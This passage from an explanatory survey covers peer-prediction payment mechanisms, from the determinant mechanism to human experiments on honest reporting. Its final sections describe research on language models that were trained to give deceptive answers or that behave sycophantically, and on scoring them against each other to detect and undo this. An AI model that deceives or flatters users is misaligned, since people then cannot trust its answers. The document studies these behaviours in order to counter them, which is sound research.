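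An expert cannot raise this number by processing his signal before he reports it, whether he merges answers, renames them or adds noise. This is the *data processing inequality*. If he merges "joyful" and "happy", he adds two rows of the table of $\Delta_{ij}$. Positive and negative entries may then cancel, so the sum of their absolute values can fall but cannot rise. The same argument covers random strategies.

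The inequality also holds whatever the colleague does with her own signal, as long as the two do not coordinate, so an expert paid in this way has no reason to predict the colleague's strategy.

The principal sees a limited number of reports, not the probabilities, but her payment must equal the mutual information on average to give the right incentives. The best-known measure, Claude Shannon's, contains logarithms, so no payment based on a fixed number of tasks equals it on average. Earlier mechanisms of this type gave exactly the right incentives only with infinitely many tasks.

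### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, solved this with a measure that contains only products of probabilities. For two signals, it is the square of the determinant

$$D=\Pr(h,h)\Pr(l,l)-\Pr(h,l)\Pr(l,h).$$

In the product-rating example, $D$ = 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04. If the reports are independent, $D$ is zero.

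The principal gives two experts the same four tasks and divides the tasks into two pairs. For each pair, she writes down 0 unless each expert gave one h and one l, in which case she writes down +1 if they agreed on both tasks and −1 if they disagreed on both. She pays each expert the product of the two numbers. Each number averages $2D$, so the payment averages $4D^2$, which is 0.0064 for honest experts.

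Suppose an expert reports h with probability $a$ after seeing h and with probability $b$ after seeing l, and his colleague does so with probabilities $a'$ and $b'$. Their strategies multiply the determinant by $(a-b)(a'-b')$, so the payment averages

$$0.0064\,(a-b)^2(a'-b')^2 .$$

Whatever his colleague does, the expert does best by reporting honestly or by always swapping the signals, since only these make $(a-b)^2$ equal to 1. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the average is $0.08\,(a-b)(a'-b')$, without the squares, so if his colleague swaps, he does best to swap too.

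The table shows the first expert's average payment under three methods:

| What the two experts do | Logarithmic rule, one task | Agreement across tasks | Determinant mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | −0.63 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| Both always report h | −0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Both swap h and l | −0.76 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| First is honest, second swaps | −0.88 | −0.08 | 0.0064 |

Kong calls a mechanism *dominantly truthful* if it meets two conditions. Honesty must maximise an expert's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. If at least one colleague with related information is honest, honesty must also have a strictly higher expected payment than any strategy except consistently renaming the answers. The second condition rules out a flat fee, which pays the same for every report. The experts need not share a prior, and the principal need not know their priors.

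For this form of dominance, Kong assumes that the tasks are independent and look alike beforehand, that each expert uses the same strategy on every task, and that the experts do not communicate. The dominance also applies only to experts who already have their signals, because if the others do no work, no payment based on their reports can make it worthwhile for an expert to work.

With $C$ possible answers, the mechanism uses a larger determinant and needs at least $2C$ tasks. The payments can become tiny. In the face-labelling example, honest experts earn about 0.0002 on average for labelling six faces, so the principal would have to multiply the payments by more than 4,000 to pay each expert 1 on average.

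### How many tasks are necessary?

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, prove that no payment based on three or fewer tasks can have the same guarantee, apart from one that always averages zero. They require the average payment to be zero for independent reports and never to rise when an expert garbles his signal. For two answers, the proof is short:

1. The probability of any particular set of reports on $k$ tasks is a product of $k$ probabilities. The average payment is therefore a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the probabilities of the pairs of reports.
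2. The average must be zero whenever the reports are independent, which means whenever $D=0$. It must therefore be a multiple of $D$.
3. An expert can always get zero by answering at random, so honesty can never earn less than zero. But $D$ can be positive or negative. For the average to stay above zero on both sides, it must be a multiple of $D^2$, which has degree four.

With two possible answers and four or five tasks, the squared determinant is the only measure that works, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six tasks, other measures also work. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment needs only three tasks. The lower bound on the number of tasks does not apply to it because its average can be negative and it relies on the experts' signals being positively correlated.

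Aznag and colleagues also find the payment rule for four tasks whose payments vary least. Experts receive 8/3 if each gave two h's and two l's and they agreed on every task or on none. They pay 4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of answers occurred once, and otherwise they neither receive nor pay anything. Even so, honest experts in the product-rating example would receive or pay something only about 10% of the time.

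Kong's 2026 paper extends the bound to any number of answers. If both experts choose among $n$ answers, $2n$ tasks are necessary as well as sufficient. If they choose among different numbers of answers, the expected payment of the expert with more choices is always zero. For example, if one person gives films one to five stars and another says only whether each film was good, no payment of this kind, based on any fixed number of films, can reward the first person on average.

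The principal can avoid these limits by not fixing the number of tasks in advance. In a method from Aznag and colleagues, she gives two experts the same tasks one by one until the first expert repeats his first answer. She pays him 1 if the second expert's answers to the first and last tasks match, and subtracts 1 if the second expert's answers to the first two tasks match.

The expert's average payment equals the amount by which his signal improves the quadratic score of a forecast of his colleague's answer. This is about 0.014 in the product-rating example, and the procedure takes three tasks on average. It works for any numbers of answers, but still assumes that he uses the same strategy on every task. In a faster version, the payment grows with the number of tasks, so an expert could increase it by deliberately not repeating his first answer.

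### Experts who care about more than the average

All these guarantees concern average payments. But a student grader may care only about reaching the score for an A, and a worker may get a bonus only above a certain score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* therefore requires honesty to give an expert at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as every other strategy does, if the other experts are honest. Anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones then does best by being honest.

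Many payments fail this test because they give a larger prize for agreement on rare answers. In the product-rating example, the logarithmic rule is equivalent to a prize of 0.28 for agreement on h and 0.48 for agreement on l. An expert wins the larger prize with probability 0.16 if he reports honestly and 0.35 if he always reports l. An expert who cares only about the larger prize should therefore always report l.

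Paying in lottery tickets solves the problem but makes the scores less sensitive to effort. The principal can recover some of that sensitivity by dividing the tasks into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

For questions with two possible answers, h and l, the paper proposes *enforced agreement*. The principal decides in advance how many of an expert's answers will count as h. If the expert gives too many h's, the principal changes randomly chosen ones to l until the number is right. She then pays the expert for each answer that agrees with his colleague's.

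Suppose she allows 65 h's in 100 ratings. An expert who says h every time has 35 randomly chosen answers changed, and then agrees with an honest colleague 54.5% of the time. Honest ratings with exactly 65 h's agree about 62.5% of the time. The proof requires positively correlated signals and does not extend to three or more possible answers. It also covers only a single expert departing from an honest equilibrium, so it does not by itself show that other equilibria become less attractive.

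### Rankings

Paying experts for simple agreement works better if the principal asks for rankings. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each expert ranks a set of items, and the principal pays him for every pair that he and a randomly chosen colleague put in the same order. If one ranks three essays A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs.

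If nothing distinguishes the items beforehand, experts who rank them have no common answer they could all give without reading, as they would if they rated them. Before reading, an expert thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better one. If he prefers A after reading both, he thinks his colleague probably does too.

The main assumption is that each expert is more likely to perceive two items in their true order than in the reverse order, whatever he perceives about the other items. Several standard models of ranking satisfy it. Chen and colleagues prove that under this assumption, an expert has the best chance of reaching any given score by being honest if the others are honest. The result holds even if experts differ in accuracy and know much more than their rankings reveal.

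They also prove that honest ranking earns higher scores than other strategies if the experts cannot coordinate on labels attached to the items. Without this restriction, everyone could rank the essays alphabetically by title and agree on every pair.

### Collusion and cheap signals

Experts who see all their tasks at once can exploit a similar weakness in the determinant mechanism. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) considers strategies that depend on the whole set of tasks, such as when a student grading a batch of assignments decides not to fail all of them. Honesty remains a best reply if the others treat each task separately, so it is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer a dominant strategy or the best-paid equilibrium.

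If two experts agree to report h, l, h, l without trying any of the four products, each earns 1 for certain, compared with an average of 0.0064 for honest reporting. Neither could gain by breaking the agreement. As with coalitions of forecasters, a rule that deters one expert from lying alone may not deter experts who lie together.

The principal can defeat this plan by shuffling the tasks separately for each expert. The two patterns then fall on different products, so the experts earn nothing on average from the plan. Shnayder and colleagues rely on the same shuffling for their mechanism. Shuffling fails if the experts can recognise the tasks, because they could then agree to answer according to the first letter of each product's name.

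Experts may not even need to coordinate in advance to report dishonestly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown pointed out that experts can base their reports on *cheap signals*, which take little effort to observe and produce more agreement than careful evaluation. In an example from Kong and Schoenebeck, half the essays are good, half are well written, and the two match 80% of the time. A careful reader judges quality correctly 70% of the time, while someone who checks only the grammar judges the writing correctly 90% of the time, and anyone can see whether an essay is long.

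Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, graders earn 0.08 per essay if they all read carefully, 0.32 if they all check the grammar, and 0.50 if they all go by length. Honest reading is not even an equilibrium. If everyone else reads carefully, a grader who checks only the grammar earns 0.096 rather than 0.08, because good grammar predicts the others' grades better than his own careful reading would.

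The theorems hold under their assumption that each expert's only information is the signal the principal wants. Kong and Schoenebeck propose also asking graders for the assessments that take little effort, and paying more for information that takes more effort. This requires careful graders to know what a hasty grader would say.

### Checking some answers

The principal can also grade some of the essays herself and pay the experts for matching her grades, which they cannot change by agreeing among themselves.

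She should pick a set of essays in which good writing is unrelated to quality. Every shortcut is then right half the time, while careful reading is still right 70% of the time. If she picks the essays at random in this example, a grader who checks only the grammar matches the true quality 74% of the time, more often than a careful reader does. The graders must not be able to tell which essays she has picked.

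She may have to check many essays or offer a large prize. If she checks a fraction $q$ of the essays and pays a prize $R$ for each match, a careful reader earns $0.2\,qR$ more per essay than someone who takes a shortcut. If the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 1, she has to check more than half of the essays when the prize is 10, and more than 5% when it is 100.

Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checks too wasteful at the scale needed to motivate a crowd, and Kong and Schoenebeck add that checks may be impossible for subjective questions, such as whether someone enjoyed a restaurant. Checks are more practical if the principal can afford large prizes or if a single error would be expensive. For a question of taste, she has no answer of her own to check reports against, so she must rely on the experts' reports about one another.

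## Do experts report more honestly under these rules?

The proofs assume that experts understand their payments, care only about their average earnings and, in equilibrium, expect one another to be honest. Researchers have rarely tested these assumptions. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more honest. He does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

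The experiments are hard to interpret because how honestly people answer doesn't show whether they understand the payments. People may answer honestly without understanding the payments, because an experimenter told them that honest answers earn more. They may also understand the payments well and use that knowledge to coordinate on a lie.

### Telling people that honesty pays

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Participants saw a list of names and terms and said which ones they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of these was lying, careless or mistaken.

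In the first experiment, 133 people took part in a laboratory. The researchers told the serum group that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, but not how it worked. The top-scoring third of this group won $25 each, as did a random third of the control group. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, 117 students took part online, saw their earnings after every item, and could earn a 25-cent bonus for each item they claimed to recognise.

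| Incentive | Real items recognised (lab) | Invented items recognised (lab) | Real items recognised (online) | Invented items recognised (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Bonus for recognising items | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Serum and bonus | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The bonus more than doubled false claims in the control groups but had almost no effect in the serum groups.

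In the laboratory, however, people did not see their scores until the end, so only the assurance that honest answers would score best could have changed what they reported. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that it would work just as well without a real mechanism. The assurance is also not strictly true, because under the serum honest answers score best only if the others are honest and the other assumptions hold.

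Weaver and Prelec calculated what the serum would have paid the laboratory group that received only the bonus. So many people in that group exaggerated that the serum would have rewarded exaggeration. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, and denying it 0.08. In the group with the serum alone, the same false claim scored −0.99 and an honest denial 0.34.

In other studies, the assurance helped by varying amounts. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 70 people earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the serum group. However, the oath group had no financial incentive to be honest.

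Weaver and Prelec also asked 114 people to vote on donating $4 each to an arts agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76% were in favour without the assurance about the serum and 47% with it. Barrage and Lee ran a similar test in 2010 and found 40% support in binding votes, 81% in hypothetical votes without the assurance and 66% in those with it. According to Lehmann, warning people about the usual bias worked as well as the assurance.

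John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the assurance in an anonymous survey of psychologists about ten questionable research practices, including fraud. They linked to Prelec's paper on the serum and made the payments to charities on the respondents' behalf. The serum group admitted to more misconduct than the control group. Nobody could check the admissions, so this is evidence of greater honesty only if few psychologists confess to things they have not done, which seems a reasonable assumption for fraud.

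When people have little reason to lie, the assurance may have no effect. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found that it did not change answers about health, well-being and language skills, although it made people slightly less likely to accept a preselected answer.

### Do people understand the payments?

To test the payments without the assurance, Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the same list of items and told them only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They made no predictions. After each answer, they saw how much they had earned for it, based on the final scores from the online experiment.

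They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the earlier serum group. But they improved with experience, and over the last 15 items they made fewer false claims than either group, though only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

This suggests that people can learn from the payments that exaggerating reduces their earnings. But the group was small, and the payments were fixed in advance, so participants could learn them without having to work out what other people would do.

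Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) explained the payments in full and did not hint that honesty was best. Their subjects guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one, and could do an extra task to draw a marble from it. One group bet on the true box, another traded an asset whose value depended on how many others chose the same side, and a third earned a flat fee. Lehmann reports that people did the most extra work when they bet on the true box, less when their pay depended on one another's answers, and least for the flat fee. So people responded to a peer-based payment that they had to understand for themselves.

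A full explanation of the payments can also make reports less honest. In 2022, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied the binarized scoring rule, which pays a single forecaster in lottery tickets. People given information about the payments reported falsely more often than those without it, typically by moving their reports towards the middle. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule, so doubts about other experts cannot explain the result.

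Some mechanisms also depend on people holding particular beliefs about one another. Zawojska and Krawczyk used choice-matching to ask residents of Warsaw how much they would pay for new solar panels. In the accompanying task, they divided a budget that could go to reforestation. The method works only if people expect those who would pay more for solar panels to also give more to reforestation. Only 54% of the participants in a separate survey expected this, and 25% expected the opposite.

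### Do people find a dishonest equilibrium?

The most direct evidence comes from *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, which reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. They recruited more than 3,000 people on the job site Mechanical Turk and told them a story in which a group of children visits a house on Halloween. The house is one of two types, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays each child according to everyone's answers.

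Groups of three or four played this game for 20 or 30 rounds. About 100 groups played under each of four payment rules. Players could not talk but saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Another 411 people played alone for pay that did not depend on what they reported.

Under one rule of the standard kind, a player earns $1.50 if he and his reference player both name one of the sweets and $1.20 if both name the other. Honest players earn $0.91 on average. When uninformative equilibria paid more than honest reporting, as they do here, most players coordinated on one of them. Most people who played alone reported honestly throughout, although they had no incentive to.

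Gao and colleagues also tried rules designed to prevent this. Under one rule for four players, a player earns the most by agreeing with exactly two of the other three. If all four always give the same answer, each earns only $0.15, while honest reporting earns $0.50 on average. Such rules stopped players from settling on a single answer but did not make them honest.

A single report is not enough to identify a player's strategy, since a player who got M&M's and reports M&M's may be honest or may always report M&M's. Gao and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from the whole sequence of reports, allowing the strategy to change over time.

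The design made coordination easy, as Lehmann points out. The same people played together repeatedly and saw how the others had answered. Honest reporting also took no effort, which favours flat pay. The experiment is a strong warning about repeated, simple tasks, but weaker evidence about a reviewer who is paired with her reference expert only once and cannot see the other reviews.

The wording may matter too. Gao and colleagues avoided words such as "lying", and told players they could claim to have either sweet. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested the effect of wording in a different game, with 159 people in a laboratory. In each round, each of two workers privately learned whether they were a beginner or an expert, then reported one or the other. Honesty was an equilibrium, but so was always claiming to be an expert, which paid the workers more at the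 expense of a third participant.

When the choices had neutral labels such as "Option A", beginners reported honestly 20% of the time. When they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", they reported honestly 65% of the time, and the dishonest equilibrium became 39 percentage points less common. Brown and colleagues also added a third option, so that lying was no longer a dominant strategy for beginners. With neutral labels, this made the dishonest equilibrium only 11 points less common, which was not statistically significant.

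These payments did not come from a scoring rule, so the result may not carry over to peer prediction. It does suggest the easy precaution of asking experts directly what they observed, so that a false report is plainly a lie. But dislike of lying cannot be the whole explanation, because the people who played alone in the Halloween game were mostly honest despite the neutral wording.

Lehmann describes two field studies of the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for agreement on rarer answers. In one, students graded each other's work, and in the other, online workers reported on themselves. Both found small but significant improvements in the quality of the reports.

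### Scoring language models against each other

Researchers have recently applied these payments to language models, whose answers people often cannot check. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) call the models that answer a question *participants*. These correspond to the experts of the earlier sections. They use *expert* for a separate model, often a much smaller one, that only makes predictions. This separate model is called the *predictor* below.

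The predictor estimates the probability of one participant's answer, $A_t$, before and after reading another participant's answer, $A_s$. The participant who gave $A_s$ scores

$$\ln\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln\Pr(A_t).$$

The score is 0.69 if reading $A_s$ doubles the predictor's probability for $A_t$, and −0.69 if reading it halves that probability. The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's total covers all pairings and predictors. In the theory, the predictor also earns a logarithmic score for its own predictions.

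When the probabilities are accurate, the average score is Shannon's mutual information between the two answers, and a participant cannot raise it by garbling its answer. Qiu and colleagues state the corresponding theorem, which builds on work by Schoenebeck and Yu. If all the models share a prior, honest answers and predictions form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score. Their second theorem allows the priors to differ. If the priors all come from the same population and there are enough participants and predictors, honesty is still an approximate equilibrium, in which no model can gain more than a small amount by lying.

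In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

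They also tested how well the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones. When a model judged the participants directly and the deceptive ones were 5 to 20 times its size, its verdicts were worse than random guesses. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the predictor. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor relies more on the answer it reads because it cannot solve the problem alone, so its predictions improve more after a helpful answer and worsen more after a misleading one.

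The pattern is not uniform, as these examples show:

| Predictor's parameters | Participants' parameters | Questions on which the honest participant scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 3 billion | 80% |
| 3 billion | 7 billion | 44% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 81% |

An answer can score highly and still be wrong. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across subjects was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, scores from a predictor with 7 billion parameters were negatively correlated with correctness.

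The scores also depend on how many participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least two of a group of four. A much smaller predictor still gave participants a reason to be honest in these groups, but its scores distinguished honest from deceptive participants less clearly when three of the four were deceptive.

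These experiments show that the scores can detect deception, and that training on them can reverse it when most other participants are honest. They do not show models choosing an equilibrium. In most of the tests, Qiu and colleagues told some participants to be honest and others to deceive, so the models were not responding to the payments.

### Training a whole group at once

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, come closer to testing which equilibrium a group reaches. They wanted to stop a model from changing its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. For each true/false question, they drew 64 answers from the model, each with a prediction of how common the answer "true" would be. They scored these with the Bayesian truth serum and trained the model to produce the higher-scoring answers. Because all 64 answers come from one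 model, training changes the whole group.

On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training used no correct answers. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

A group that always swaps "true" and "false" scores as well as an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that the model avoids this swap because it starts out mostly honest, and mixing honest and inverted answers scores worse than giving only one kind. If all the answers and predictions agree, every score is zero, so training no longer changes the model. This happened in two training runs, one of them without the reward for accurate predictions.

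In experiments by Mytsyk and colleagues, training a model with a scoring rule that has an honest equilibrium was not enough to make the model honest. The robust Bayesian truth serum has such an equilibrium, but training with it did not reduce the model's dishonesty. Training with the Peer Truth Serum did, although honest reporting is not its highest-scoring equilibrium. They conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more is what reduces dishonesty, but they compared only four mechanisms on one set of questions.

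### Can AI agents reason about what others know?

In equilibrium, an expert has to anticipate how the others' reports depend on their signals. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests this ability in a prediction market where three language models trade. Each trader learns some of three yes/no facts, such as whether sales in a country will exceed a million. They take turns buying and selling an asset that pays 1 if the answer to the market's question is yes. Together they know enough to be certain of the answer.

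A theorem of Michael Ostrovsky implies that, for the questions Galanis chose, the price reaches the truth in every Nash equilibrium if trading continues for long enough. Three trades are enough if traders maximise their payment in the current round and all know this. Peer prediction, by contrast, also has uninformative equilibria.

The first wave, in January 2026, consisted of 1,772 markets with eight models:

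| The answer is yes if | The true facts | Each trader knows | Median probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two facts are yes | All are yes | One fact | Almost 1 |
| All three facts are yes | One is no | One fact | Almost 1 |
| All three facts are yes | All are yes | One fact | 0.73 |
| Exactly two facts are yes | All are yes | Two facts | 0.50 |

In the hardest case, each trader knows every fact except one:

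1. Trader 1 knows that facts 2 and 3 are yes. The answer depends on fact 1, so he sets the price at 0.5. Had facts 2 and 3 both been no, he would have set it at 0, so everyone learns that at least one of them is yes.
2. Trader 2 knows facts 1 and 3. If fact 3 were no, he could now work out that fact 2 is yes, and he would move the price to 0 or 1. Instead he leaves it at 0.5, which reveals that fact 3 is yes.
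3. Trader 3 already knows that facts 1 and 2 are yes. He now knows that all three are, so he should move the price to 0.

Trader 3 can get this right only by working out why trader 2 did nothing. Galanis compares the models' difficulty with results from experiments in which most people manage no more than two steps of such reasoning.

He ran another 576 markets in April 2026 with the strongest models then available from three companies. These models did better on the three easier questions but not on the hardest. On that question, fewer markets ended with a price that strongly favored the wrong answer, and more ended with a price near 0.5. These results may not hold for later models.

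A wrong price in these markets is evidence that the traders were not playing the equilibrium, but a right price is weaker evidence that they were. In the second row of the table, for instance, the last trader's own fact determines the answer, so he can set the right price without learning anything from the others.

Telling traders to plan ahead made no detectable difference to accuracy, and neither did letting them post public comments. In their comments, traders revealed more of what they knew in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when the market might be about to close. But they did the same in rounds 3 and 6 of markets that they knew would last nine rounds, so the pattern is not good evidence of strategic timing.
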